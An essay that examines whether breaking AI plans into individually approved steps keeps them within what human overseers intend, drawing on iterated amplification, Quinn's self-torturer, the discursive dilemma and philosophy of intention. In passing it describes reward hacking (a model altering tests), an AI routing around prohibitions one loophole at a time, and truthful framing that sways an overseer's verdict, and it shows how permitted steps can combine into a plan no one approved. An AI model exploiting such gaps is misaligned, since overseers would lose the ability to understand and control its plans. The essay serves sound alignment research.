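# Task decomposition as a way to keep AI plans within what humans can intend

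## Plans their principals cannot conceive, and the idea of cutting them into steps

Task decomposition is the practice of dividing a task into subtasks that people or machines do, or judge, separately and then recombine. Some AI safety researchers have proposed using it to keep a capable AI system within the bounds of what its *principal*, the person or group it serves, can intend. An AI may come up with a *plan* (a sequence or tree of steps towards a goal, with the effects the AI expects from them) that its principal could not have thought of and cannot understand as a whole. The principal may still be able to judge the steps separately. If the AI acts only on steps that the principal, or an *overseer* who judges on the principal's behalf, has approved, then perhaps whatever it does remains something the principal intended.

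The proposal is easier to assess after considering two simpler ones, which are to forbid the AI from doing what people don't want and to build it to do what they intend.

### From prohibitions to intentions

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, describes a hypothetical case of the first kind. Programmers give an AI the goal of human happiness. While it is weak, it tells jokes and helps people take out the garbage. As it grows more capable, it comes up with the idea of giving people heroin. The programmers notice in time and add a penalty for that, so the AI turns to cocaine. They penalise every drug on the list of prohibited drugs, and it looks into inventing one that is not on the list. They penalise drugging people by force, and it considers paying humans to do it, then later an advertising campaign to persuade people to take drugs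 voluntarily.

In round *i* the AI maximises a utility function *U*ᵢ, a numerical score for outcomes, and finds an optimum *X*ᵢ that the programmers dislike. They add a penalty *P*ᵢ that covers *X*ᵢ, so that *U*ᵢ₊₁ = *U*ᵢ + *P*ᵢ. The new function still contains whatever made *X*ᵢ score well, so when the AI's range of options widens again, its new optimum tends to lie just outside what the penalty covers.

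This happens only when the AI searches for actions by their consequences, the domain is too rich for anyone to list every similar alternative to a forbidden act, and there is no exact definition of a good result. A ban on the centre square in tic-tac-toe works because one can check every other square. For human behaviour, Arbital offers only an analogy, which it describes as loose. When a law bans a profitable practice, a similar one that barely complies often replaces it. One commenter on the entry thinks goals with ad hoc exceptions look so "totally doomed" that reasonable researchers will not build them, which is more a reason to look for another approach than an objection.

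An assistant who cared about what his employer meant would not look for loopholes in the employer's instructions. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, based his definition of alignment on this idea. *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (Christiano, 2018) says an AI *A* is aligned with an operator *H* when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". In a later interview with AXRP (2021), a podcast on AI risk, he called this property *intent alignment*. It concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. If an assistant buys apples because he believes *H* likes them, but *H* prefers oranges, the assistant is aligned but mistaken. An aligned AI would also try to judge when to ask, weighing how much the choice matters to *H* against how annoying the question would be.

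With intent alignment, unlike a list of prohibitions, nobody who bans heroin has to foresee cocaine as well, because the AI is not trying to get around the ban. Intent alignment may also tolerate more flaws in the AI. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that small defects of motive become dangerous when an AI pushes a long-term goal of its own to the extreme, and that safe instruction-following tolerates much more error. But intent alignment depends on what "what H wants" means, and Christiano conceded in the same post that this phrase is "even more problematic" than the notion of an AI's trying. He counted clarifying it as part of the alignment problem.

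### When the principal lacks the concepts

Capable systems are useful partly because they find things that people do not. In *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky (2015) calls an agent uncontainable when a person cannot hold all of its possible strategies in her own mind. His standard example is the chess computer Deep Blue, because anyone who could predict each of its moves could play at least as well as it did. He calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable when it knows facts we lack and can use them in strategies we would not recognise as good even if we saw them. For example, someone from the 11th century who saw a sketch of an air conditioner would not recognise it as a way to cool a house.

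A related entry, *Strong uncontainability*, states the condition more exactly. A person who hears the whole strategy, down to the blueprint, still does not expect it to work until she learns further facts, such as how pressure relates to temperature. Such a plan is a *novel strategy* in the full sense, because it works for reasons its overseer would not have foreseen.

Missing concepts are a worse obstacle than missing facts, because people's wants are made of concepts. *The Pointers Problem* gives the example of someone who cares whether ghosts are happy. She wants them to be happy, not merely to believe that they are, and if there are no ghosts, it is unclear what an AI should do for her. On this account, human values are defined inside a person's own model of the world and may have no meaning outside it. Asking her to rank the AI's possible actions directly does not solve this problem,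 because she cannot trace all their effects, her model may predict them badly, and some actions may not fit into her model at all, as genetic engineering might not have fitted into a premodern thinker's.

Take an invented case. Marta chairs a fishing cooperative of forty boats and asks an AI to keep the catch steady for twenty years. The AI returns a schedule that gives every boat a different quota each day. The schedule works because of a statistical relation between the movements of the fleet and the breeding of the fish, and Marta has no concept of that relation. The AI could truthfully explain its plan like this:

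> The quotas rotate, so the boats never fish the same part of the stock at once. Over a year each skipper lands about what he lands now, and the stock recovers.

It could also, just as truthfully, explain it like this:

> The quotas work only if no skipper can predict his own. Forty families won't be able to plan their week, and the scheme will fail if you publish it.

After the first explanation Marta says yes, because a cooperative exists so that its members can take turns on a shared fishing ground. After the second she says no, because a chair should not hide information about her members' livelihoods from them. Neither explanation contains a falsehood, and Marta reasons correctly both times.

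If Marta hears both explanations, she has to decide whether the schedule is more like taking turns or more like keeping a secret. To the AI, rotation and unpredictability are a single feature, but Marta formed her views on turns and secrets in situations where one occurred without the other. She may not be able to tell from those views which comparison matters here. She will reach some decision, but it may depend on which explanation she heard first or which comparison the AI happened to choose.

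Philosophers say that people intend things *under a description*. If Marta signs after the first explanation, she intends to share the ground by turns. She does not intend to keep her members ignorant, although the schedule she has signed does that too. Her intention can't guide an AI that is trying to do what she intends, because it depends on the words the AI chooses. In the case of the apples, the assistant could be wrong about what *H* wanted, because *H* preferred oranges. Here there may be no settled fact about what Marta wants until someone explains the plan to her, and the explanation then helps determine what she wants.

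Armstrong (2018), in *The limits of corrigibility*, raised a similar difficulty about *corrigibility*, which he described as being helpful to the user and keeping the user in control. He imagined a billionaire who wants to leave his money to a good charity, has only vague ideas about what makes a charity good, and asks his valet to educate him. The valet could focus on administrative costs, appeal to his emotions, or steer him towards animal or health charities. All of these approaches fit the billionaire's undeveloped values, but each leads to a different will. Armstrong concluded that a powerful AI cannot keep such a person in control without first working out his true values, and that once it has done so, deferring to him adds little.

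Christiano answered in the comments that the user can question the AI. If it admits that it is trying to make the user believe something, the user can tell it to stop, and if it lies, further questions are likely to expose an inconsistency. This is a fair test for deceit, but another commenter, Wei Dai, pointed out that it is much weaker against honest influence. An AI that gives too much weight to certain kinds of argument, and presents them as clearly as it can, may lead its user to a wrong conclusion while answering every question truthfully. Rohin Shah, also replying to Armstrong, held that nearly anything the valet does is acceptable so long as he has no ulterior motive. He may be right about the valet, but the difficulty remains that if several incompatible wills are all acceptable, the billionaire's intention did not pick out one of them.

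More recent work has not solved this problem. *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* reviews several attempts to separate good counsel from manipulation, none of which its author found usable. One attempt penalises the AI for any change in what the human values, but true information alone can change what a person wants. Another judges counsel by the conclusions the person would reach alone, with unlimited time and in good conditions. The author thinks this is worth considering but has no idea how to train an AI to care about it. It also doesn't resolve Marta's case, because even with unlimited time to reflect she must acquire the missing concept by some route, and different routes may leave her with different views.

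Some requests are still determinate. Someone who asks for a train ticket to Lyon wants something definite, and most explanations of how the AI bought it would satisfy her. The problem grows as the concepts in the plan get further from the principal's own, so it is worst for the plans that would make a very capable AI worth having.

### Judging the work instead of the result

If Marta's verdict on the whole plan swings with the explanation, it may help to ask her about something smaller. Arbital's story about happiness ends with a similar recommendation, to let the AI choose among strategies that people have actively allowed instead of trying to exclude the bad ones from everything it can conceive. Decomposition is a way to do this for plans too large to allow all at once. The AI or a person divides the plan into *steps*, and an overseer gives or withholds *approval* for each, judging whether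 to take the step before she sees its results. Christiano's iterated amplification, which builds a capable AI's judgement from many small human judgements, is a scheme of this kind.

Most of the systems at issue today are *language models*, neural networks that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers then train them further to answer questions, write code and carry out tasks. This training includes *reinforcement learning*, in which the system tries something, receives a numerical reward, and changes so that behaviour with a high reward becomes more frequent. The reward only approximates what the designers want, so a system can earn a high reward through behaviour they would reject if they understood it. This is called *reward hacking*. For example, a model rewarded when its program passes a set of tests might learn to alter the tests. Reward hacking can also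 be multi-step, where several actions together earn an undeserved reward that none would earn alone.

Approving steps in advance is one form of a more general choice about what to reward and check. *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, published in early 2022 by Ought, the research organisation behind the AI research assistant Elicit, describes two options. *Outcome supervision* adjusts a system according to how well its final results score. *Process supervision* breaks the task into reasoning steps that people can understand and supervises those steps directly. In Ought's example, a business adviser trained on outcomes learns to make the trades and hires that bring the best returns, so it optimises for what looks good in hindsight. An adviser trained on process imitates decisions that look good in foresight to a supervisor, who has AI tools to help her examine them.

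People already trust some things because they understand the process, without any record of outcomes. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and the plan for deploying it; they had no track record of similar telescopes to rely on. Ought argued that process supervision helps with tasks such as forecasts over decades, where data on outcomes are difficult or impossible to gather. The safety argument is that any measurable outcome is a proxy that does not fully separate what is good from what only seems good, and that a capable system will eventually tamper with the sensors if that is an easier way to raise its score. A supervisor who never scores the outcome gives the system no such measure to tamper with, but it can still aim for her approval, and how safe that is depends on how well she judges.

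### Three conditions

Decomposition can keep an AI's plans within what its principal intends only if the overseer can judge the steps correctly. Marta's case suggests that a step is small enough if she would give the same verdict on it after any accurate explanation. Smaller steps make an overseer harder to sway, but they also leave her knowing less about what she is approving. *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* describes a similar problem for an AI that has to learn from a person what understanding and corrigibility are. Large chunks of material risk corrupting the person who judges them, while small chunks leave out information the AI needs.

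Approvals must also have the property of *composition*, which means that if every part passes, the whole would pass too. Ordinary error already makes this hard to achieve, since an overseer who is right 99 times in 100, with independent mistakes, judges a hundred steps all correctly only about 37% of the time. Even perfect judgement of the parts would not be enough. Suppose that the AI asks Marta to approve one boat's quota for one day, and she correctly finds nothing wrong with it. After a year she has made 14,600 such decisions and put into force the very schedule that she would have refused under its second description. Because the ban applies to single steps, the nearest way round it is a combination of steps. An AI that searches for a way to its goal through permitted steps may therefore even be drawn to sequences like this, just as the happiness machine was drawn to cocaine.

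Finally, enough of the AI's value has to remain. Christiano illustrated the dilemma to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, with an AI that proposes building a particle accelerator in a certain way and supports this with an inscrutable argument about physics. One can approve the plan and see what happens, or refuse and give up "some large space of possible things your AI could do". Ought also saw a competitive disadvantage, since by any single metric a system trained as a whole on its results could almost always beat one made of separately meaningful parts. An overseer who rejected every move she could not see the point of might have rejected Move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played and expert commentators at first took for a mistake.

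The air conditioner example offers some hope. Nobody in the 10th century could have approved the blueprint, but someone could have explained it in pieces. Air warms when compressed, as anyone can feel by touching a pump. If the compressed air cools and then expands, it gets colder still. A householder could have checked both facts before being asked about the machine. Decomposition would then give the overseer the missing concepts along with the steps, without ruling out the novel strategy. *Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether every strategy can be explained this way. It makes the comparison with a chimpanzee that encounters an air conditioner, which no sequence of explanations would help.

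## Quinn's self-torturer, who accepts every step and rejects the outcome

Marta's 14,600 sound decisions put into effect a schedule that she would have refused. Her lack of a concept, or the AI that arranged the steps, might explain this. *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, by the philosopher Warren Quinn (1990), describes a case where neither explanation applies. The chooser knows from the beginning where the steps lead, nobody misleads him, and each step still looks worth taking.

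A man agrees to wear a medical device that passes electric current through his body. Its dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000, and the current rises so little from one setting to the next that he cannot feel the difference. At the start of each week, he may try any settings and compare them, after which the dial returns to where it was. He can then leave it there or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000. He may advance only once a week, and each advance is permanent.

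If he always advances, he reaches the last setting after 1,000 weeks, a little over nineteen years, with $10 million. By then he is in so much pain that he would gladly give back all the money to return to 0. White (2015), in *The Problem of Self-Torture*, adds that the pain at any one moment need not be extreme, since the man will have it for the rest of his life. The weekly experiments let him feel setting 1,000 before he takes any payment, so he knows in advance how it feels.

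Yet for every setting *n* he has good reason to prefer *n* + 1, where he feels no worse and is $10,000 richer. He also has good reason to prefer 0 to 1,000, so his preferences are *intransitive*. Quinn thought most of us resemble this man in some way, for instance because we like to eat but also care about our appearance. White's own example is a doughnut shop on his way to the train. One doughnut makes practically no difference to his weight, health or bank balance, however many he has already eaten.

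The puzzle remains even if the man can just feel each increase in pain, as Tenenbaum and Raffman (2012) point out in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*. In their version, each step pays $100,000. That much money still seems worth a slight increase in pain, even though no amount seems worth lasting agony.

### Where the mistake lies

The obvious advice is to decide in advance where to stop and then stop there, but it is hard to explain why he should keep to his decision. If he resolved to stop at 300, he would face the same offer there as in every other week, and 301 would still look better than 300. Quinn's answer, as White reports it, was that a reasonable strategy still binds a person if he correctly anticipated all the facts when he adopted it, including his later preferences. The man learns nothing at 300 that he did not know at 0. Michael Bratman, a philosopher of action,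 appealed to regret instead. The man can foresee that he will regret abandoning his plan, because keeping to it is his best protection against going all the way up.

White adopts Erik Carlson's proposal that the man should plan to stop at the highest setting he prefers to every lower one. If he cannot make such fine comparisons, he should compare settings at wider intervals, such as 0, 50, 100 and 150, until he finds a clear reversal in his preferences. If he prefers 300 to every earlier setting in that series but definitely likes 350 less than some earlier setting, he should stop at 300. This works because he can feel a difference of fifty settings but not of one.

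White objects that a plan explains the mistake only for people who made one. A man might make no plan, trust himself to stop in time, and end up at 1,000. He has broken no resolution, but he has surely gone wrong. One can criticise him for failing to plan, but another man who also made no plan might happen to stop at a sensible point and avoid the worst of the error.

Another reply denies that every step is rational, and simple arithmetic supports it. Let *V*(*n*) measure how good setting *n* is for the man, with money and pain taken together. Then

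*V*(1,000) − *V*(0) = [*V*(1) − *V*(0)] + [*V*(2) − *V*(1)] + … + [*V*(1,000) − *V*(999)].

If the left side is negative, at least one bracket on the right must be negative too. So at least one step leaves him worse off overall, whatever he feels when he takes it. Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, whose argument Tenenbaum and Raffman discuss, suggested how he could find evidence of this. In a trial period, he describes his pain at each setting many times and then receives a record of his words. At one setting he may have said "slightly painful" 96.3% of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time, and at the next setting 96% and 4%. He cannot feel the difference on any one occasion, but the record gives him reason to expect more pain at the higher setting.

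Tenenbaum and Raffman think this reply also rules out reasonable choices. They imagine Barry, whose bad back already hurts as much as the device would at some high setting. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and he knows they will not ask again. Surely he may accept. But if the value of a step depends only on where it begins and ends, then at some level of pain Barry must refuse the injection, just as the self-torturer must refuse to advance.

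They also describe a smoker whose cigarettes do no cumulative damage, but each carries a small, independent chance of causing cancer. If that chance were one in a thousand, smoking a thousand cigarettes would carry a risk of about 63%, yet the trade-off would be the same at the last cigarette as at the first. A theory that assesses each cigarette separately must therefore approve all of them or none, even though it seems rational to smoke a few and then quit.

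Tenenbaum and Raffman's own solution is that the man has a *vague project*, that of living a life relatively free of pain. Writing a book is a similar project, because the writer must work on many days but can skip any particular one without the book failing. A person can therefore fail at a vague project through an irrational pattern of choices, even if no single choice is irrational. Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, objects that this may only restate the paradox of the heap, in which removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else, yet removing them all does. If so, the puzzle gives no reason to revise the usual theory of rational choice.

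This dispute matters much less than one might expect to someone who has to approve steps, because on either view the man can't rely on his weekly verdicts. If Arntzenius and McCarthy are right, he needs a more precise measure than his own feelings, and if Tenenbaum and Raffman are right, he needs to look at the whole series.

White thinks Tenenbaum and Raffman give the man no guidance about any particular week, and he offers a rule. The man may advance from *n* to *n* + 1 only if that advance could have been part of a plan that would have been reasonable to adopt at the outset, whether or not he adopted one. The man should ask whether everything he has gained since 0 is worth all the pain he has added since 0, not just whether $10,000 is worth one more increment. The rule does not forbid Barry's injection, because Barry faces a single choice rather than a series. It applies only to someone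 who could have planned for the whole period, knew or should have known that some plans would be unreasonable, and has since met no relevant surprise.

An overseer may fail to meet those conditions. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an *amnesiac* self-torturer, who forgets every earlier stage, believes that an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect further offers. He too ends in agony, yet each of his choices seems reasonable given what he knew. A person who approves each step of a plan without seeing the others is in much the same position, and could approve all 1,000 advances without making an identifiable mistake. She can use White's rule only if she also sees where the series began, how far it has gone and what is likely to follow.

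### Three judges and two propositions

Adding more overseers does not solve the problem and can create a new one. List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, studied how a group can combine its members' views on connected propositions into a collective view. Let *p* be "the first half of the plan is acceptable" and *q* be "the second half is acceptable", and suppose the plan is acceptable exactly when both halves are.

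| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | accepts | accepts | accepts |
| Judge B | accepts | rejects | rejects |
| Judge C | rejects | accepts | rejects |
| Majority | accepts | accepts | rejects |

Each judge is consistent. Two of the three accept *p*, two accept *q*, and only one accepts both. Philosophers call this the *discursive dilemma*. It gets worse with more parts. If ten judges vote on ten steps and each objects to a different one, every step passes nine to one, but no judge accepts the whole plan.

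List and Pettit proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. No procedure can meet a few undemanding conditions and always give the group a complete and consistent set of judgements. The procedure must accept any combination of consistent individual views, count all members equally, and settle each proposition by the same rule, based only on members' views of that proposition. A group can avoid the problem by giving up one of these conditions. For example, it might vote on the two halves and treat the plan as approved if both pass. Its judgements are then consistent, but here it carries out a plan that two of its three members reject.

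In this example the plan has no hidden feature, since by stipulation each judge accepts it whenever they accept both halves. Composition holds for each judge but fails for the group, which accepts both halves without accepting the plan. A scheme that assigns steps to different people, or puts each step to a vote, therefore needs a way to check whether anyone accepts the whole plan.

### What it takes to intend a plan

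Accepting a plan and intending it may also differ. The modern discussion of intention goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957), which describes a man working the handle of a water pump. He is moving his arm, pumping water, replenishing the supply of a house and poisoning the people who live there. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret Anscombe*, he may also be clicking out a steady rhythm or making a funny shadow on a rock. As with Marta's signature, he need not intend the action under every description that is true of it.

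To test whether a man is doing something intentionally under a given description, Anscombe would ask him why he is doing it. If he answers "I didn't know I was doing that", he is not doing it intentionally under that description. In an example from the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention, Oedipus intentionally strikes a person and unintentionally strikes his father with the same blow.

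When the descriptions do apply, the answers connect them. He moves his arm *because* he is operating the pump, and he operates it *because* he is sending water to the house. Anscombe compared his knowledge of this order to that of someone who directs the construction of a building from elsewhere, without seeing the site or receiving reports, by giving orders for everything the workers do. If all goes well, the director knows what the workers have built, since he knows how each task serves the others. An overseer who approves the same tasks one by one may know just as many of them, but she can only list them, without being able to say why each is done.

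A person's intentions also depend on which description we choose, and that choice can be abused. Anscombe, a Catholic, condemned contraception but defended couples who avoid pregnancy by having sex only on infertile days. She argued that the acts differ even when the further aim is the same. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Bernard Williams and Michael Tanner replied that she was picking the descriptions that gave her the result she wanted. Any adviser who writes the descriptions that someone else approves would be open to the same suspicion.

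In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), Bratman shifts attention from single acts to plans, and treats intentions as elements of plans that are usually partial. Someone who decides in March to visit her sister in August has a real intention, although she has not chosen a train or a present. The intention gives her a reason to look for trains and to turn down a job that would take up all of August. Plans like this coordinate what a person does at different times and what several people do together, according to Metapsychology's review of Bratman's later book *Planning, Time, and Self-Governance*.

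Since intentions serve this function together, there is rational pressure to combine them. Bratman, in *Rational Planning Agency*, calls this norm *agglomerativity*. Roughly, a person who intends *A* and intends *B* should be able to intend *A and B*, and if she can't, she should change at least one of those intentions. The self-torturer would fail this test. If he fully intended each of the thousand advances, he would be under pressure to intend going from 0 to 1,000, which he would reject at once. But people do not always follow this norm, and he can escape the pressure for years by forming each intention only in the week he acts on it.

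Peet (2023), in *Contrastive Intentions*, offers another way to describe the self-torturer's evasion. On Peet's account, a person always intends one action *rather than* some alternative. This would mean that each week the man intends to turn the dial to the next setting rather than leave it where it is. He can do that a thousand times without ever intending to have the setting he has reached rather than 0.

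Someone can combine intentions into a plan without intending all the plan's effects. A person who runs a noisy generator during a power cut may know that it will wake the neighbours, but she does not look for ways to wake them, and her plan has not failed if they sleep through it. Rozeboom (2015), in *Side Effects and the Structure of Deliberation*, explains why such cases are puzzling. Three claims seem true but can't all be: a rational person can foresee an important effect without intending it, her decision covers the effect if she took it into account when she deliberated, and people intend whatever they decide to do. Bratman gave up the last claim. On his view, a person decides on the whole package but intends only some of it. Rozeboom agrees, and tries to explain which parts of a decision become intentions.

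The decision still has to take in the rest of the package. Rozeboom gives the example of a father who cannot both attend a job interview and collect his child from school. He decides to go to the interview and treats the child being left at school as something he merely predicts. Rozeboom argues that the father has not fully settled what to do, because he has not become willing to accept that outcome. Bratman had warned against a related mistake he called "Divide and Ignore", in which someone notices an option's drawbacks but sets them aside without asking how they bear together on the choice. A procedure that shows the overseer each step's small drawback, but never the drawbacks combined, builds this mistake into the overseer's work.

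### Permitting a plan and intending it

The argument that approved steps can add up to an intended plan starts from the observation that people normally intend things with few of the details in mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who is intentionally eating some jelly beans, but not any specific number of them. Similarly, a client who commissions a house intends the house and leaves the pipes to the plumber. Nobody would say the plumbing was done against her will because she never thought about the diameter of a pipe. If human intentions had to cover every detail, people would intend almost nothing they do with others. On this view, an AI's principal can intend a plan that she knows only by a general description, such as "keep the catch steady within these limits", and her approval of particular steps only adds to what she already intends.

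This is right about details but less convincing about the relations between steps, because stepwise approval supplies the details without the outline that connects them. In Bratman's partial plans, a person settles the larger aim and its outline first and fills in the particulars later. The client has seen drawings of the house before anyone asks her about a pipe. Marta has an aim (a steady catch) and thousands of particulars (this boat, this day, this quota), but she lacks the account of how the quotas produce the catch, which includes the secrecy she would object to.

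The schedule works by means of the skippers' ignorance, so she cannot treat that ignorance as a side effect either. If she understood how the schedule works and still signed, she would intend the ignorance as a means. If she does not understand this, she has neither intended nor accepted it. No other human intended it either, if nobody else had the relation in mind. The AI may have represented the relation, but the AI's intention cannot substitute for its principal's.

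White holds the self-torturer responsible for going from 0 to 400, whether or not he intends it under that description, because of what he knew, or was in a position to know, when he began. The same reasoning might make Marta responsible for the schedule, but the less of the whole an overseer could have seen, the weaker the case for holding them responsible. An organisation could therefore collect a signature for every step and still have nobody answerable for the result.

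It is also doubtful that approving something is a way of intending it. Anscombe compared a man's shopping list with a detective's record of what the man buys. The shopping list expresses the man's intention if he wrote it, and is an order if his wife gave it to him. Either way, if butter is on the list and he buys margarine, the mistake is in what he did. If the detective's record doesn't match what he bought, the mistake is in the record. A permit differs from both, because when an official permits a shop to sell butter and the shop sells none, nobody has made a mistake. The official authorised the sale without intending it to happen.

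Permissions also lack the pressure to combine that Bratman found in intentions. A librarian can allow each of forty readers to borrow the only copy of a book this week, but she could not rationally intend that all forty do so. If an overseer's approvals are like the librarian's, then approving every step commits her to nothing about the steps taken together, and it would be a mistake to infer from her approvals that she intends the plan.

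An overseer who judges that a step *should* be taken goes further than the librarian, and her approval is closer to an order. Whether it also expresses an intention depends on what else she would do. If she would look for another way to achieve the step's purpose when the step fails, and would refuse other steps that conflict with it, she is treating it as part of her own plan. If she would just wait for the next request, she has authorised someone else's plan. Authorisation is useful because it can stop an AI from doing anything she has refused, but it is a weaker result than decomposition was meant to deliver.

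### Which properties can be checked step by step

Some properties hold for a whole plan whenever they hold for each of its steps. If no step takes a boat outside the cooperative's waters or spends money from the pension fund, the plan as a whole doesn't either. We can call a property *step-checkable* if every sequence of steps that each have it also has it as a whole. To test a property, an overseer can try to invent a series of steps that would each pass but would fail as a whole. "Causes no noticeable pain" is not step-checkable, because each turn of Quinn's dial causes no noticeable pain but the turns together do.

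| What matters about the plan | What the judge of a single step misses | What someone must check in addition |
|---|---|---|
| It stays within a fixed boundary | Nothing | Nothing |
| Cumulative effect | Many amounts, each too small to count | The running total, compared with the starting point |
| Interaction | An effect that needs two or more steps together | Combinations, and the reason why each step is there |
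| Irreversibility | The loss of acceptable places to stop | Which exits remain, before each step that closes one |

Cumulative effects are the easiest of these problems to fix. If the overseer knows which quantity matters, whether pain, money or risk, she can set a limit before the work begins and keep a running total. She can then check at every step whether the plan as a whole is still within the limit. Carlson's wider intervals serve a similar purpose for quantities she can judge only when the differences are large.

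Interactions are harder to check because there are so many. Marta's 14,600 decisions contain more than 106 million pairs, even before counting larger groups, so nobody could check every combination. It helps more to ask why each step is there, as Anscombe would have. A reason that mentions other steps ("this boat stays in port so that its skipper cannot work out the pattern") shows how the steps are related, provided that whoever gives the reason knows it and states it fully. Even then, the overseer has to judge a description of a larger part of the plan, and her verdict may depend on its wording, as Marta's did.

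A review of the whole plan has to come while there is still an acceptable place to stop, because the steps can't be reversed. The self-torturer knows that each advance is final, but he can't tell from the dial when he passes the last setting at which it would have been reasonable to stop. White concedes that his rule may fail beyond that point, since it is unclear whether planning to stop at 998 would have been more or less unreasonable than planning to stop at 999.

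## Iterated amplification as a tree of small human judgements

Christiano's scheme for building an AI's judgement out of many small human judgements developed from his 2014 proposal for an AI that does whatever its overseer would approve of. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, the overseer is Hugh and the AI is Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

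Most chess programs look for moves that win, but Arthur would look for moves that Hugh would call good after studying them. It would pass over a brilliant move that Hugh could never appreciate. It would also miss a move if it was too weak a player to realise that Hugh would admire it. So the weaker player limits how good Arthur's decisions can be.

In return for accepting this limit, Hugh gets an agent that should fail less dangerously. If Hugh is too apathetic to rate actions carefully, Arthur does careless work but does not pursue a distorted version of Hugh's values. No one has to fix a goal in advance either, because when a situation is unforeseen, Arthur does what Hugh would approve of. MONA, a much later training method, also relies on an overseer's approval of individual steps.

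Arthur's actions depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. Suppose Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing, and believes Hugh knows whether it will. If Hugh gives 1 to the best action and 0 to every other, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99 and waiting has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by making his ratings reflect how bad each mistake would be. If driving onto a collapsing bridge scores −1,000 and needless caution scores −1, the expected rating of driving is −10 and that of waiting is about −1, so Arthur waits.

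Since Hugh's ability limits Arthur's, making Hugh more capable can improve Arthur's decisions. Arthur only predicts ratings, so it can predict those of a hypothetical Hugh who has advantages the real one lacks. This Hugh can spend hours on a choice that Arthur makes in a fraction of a second, with help from assistants and powerful computers. He can also rate smaller decisions, such as which line of play a chess program should explore next, and the program as a whole may then play much better than he does. Arthur could also help Hugh oversee a more capable successor to Arthur, which is the idea that iterated amplification builds on.

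Rating smaller decisions brings back the problem of composition. Arbital's essay argues that if Hugh is coherent, steps he rates highly lead to behaviour he would approve of, just as steps that each maximise some quantity lead to behaviour that maximises it. Quinn's self-torturer shows how demanding this coherence condition is. The essay also accepts that an agent made of approval-directed parts may make decisions too subtle for Hugh to understand, and counts this as an advantage. This makes the agent more useful, but Hugh can hardly intend a decision he cannot understand.

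Most of Hugh's approvals are also hypothetical. The arrangement appeals to him partly because he can relax while many agents predict his ratings. If Arthur sells Hugh's car without Hugh knowing, then by Anscombe's test Hugh is not selling it intentionally, no matter how highly he would have rated the sale.

### Training an AI on a person with helpers

Iterated amplification turns the strengthening of Hugh into a training method. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, intended it for tasks "beyond human scale", such as setting economic policy, where nobody can demonstrate the right answer or quickly recognise it. According to Ought's *Scalable mechanisms for solving cognitive tasks*, the two obvious ways of training an AI on such tasks both fail. People cannot demonstrate better solutions than they can find themselves, and if they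 reward whichever solution seems best, the AI learns to produce solutions that seem good.

The method starts with a person, *H*, and an agent, *A*, which at first answers questions at random. It then repeats two operations:

1. *Amplification.* *H* receives a question and thinks of a smaller question that would help her answer it. A copy of *A* answers that one. *H* may ask several more, choosing each in the light of the answers so far, and then writes her own answer to the original question. The team of *H* and her copies of *A* is called Amplify(*H*, *A*).
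2. *Distillation.* Training adjusts *A* until it can reproduce the team's answers directly and quickly, without *H*.

If *A*ₙ is the agent after *n* rounds, then *A*ₙ₊₁ = Distil(Amplify(*H*, *A*ₙ)). In the first round *A*'s answers are useless, so *H* can answer only questions she could have answered alone, and *A* learns to copy those answers. In the next round *H* can break a slightly harder question into questions that *A* has learned to answer, and *A* learns to answer the harder one. Training makes progress as long as *H* working with copies of *A* does even a little better than a single copy of *A*.

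*H* need not always be a real person. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this version of the scheme *imitative amplification*, and also has the team inspect the model from time to time during training.

A similar loop had already produced very strong players of Go and chess. A search through possible moves improves on the neural network's first choice, the network learns to imitate the result of the search, and the better network then guides a better search. The rules of Go determine who has won, which gives the search an outside objective, but iterated amplification has no such objective. Christiano and colleagues wrote that its objective is only implicit in how *H* divides questions and combines the answers, and they wanted *A* to learn what to aim for and become competent through the same process.

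### Humans consulting humans

If every round of training worked perfectly and the rounds never ended, the AI would answer as *H* would if she could consult unlimited copies of herself. Christiano (2018) called this ideal HCH, short for *Humans Consulting HCH*, the paper's title. In the paper's example, Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. Christiano considered this the best precise definition available of a person's "enlightened judgment".

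Because the definition refers to itself, it does not always determine an answer. If every Hugh passes his question on unchanged, no Hugh ever works on it. A commenter on the post suggested a strategy that avoids this, in which each Hugh answers the questions he can and divides the others into smaller ones. Another commenter pointed out that some strange answers also satisfy the definition. For example, if an answer were so persuasive that anyone who read it repeated it, every Hugh could give that answer because he had received it from another Hugh. Christiano agreed that ruling out such solutions would take work.

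He also distinguished the hope that any AI approximating HCH would be as capable as its learning method allows from the hope that it would still reflect the human's judgement. He called both uncertain, and a tree could satisfy either without the other. For example, a tree of a million cautious people might faithfully express their principal's wishes but never solve anything difficult. A tree that could design a new drug might pursue a plan that none of its members would endorse.

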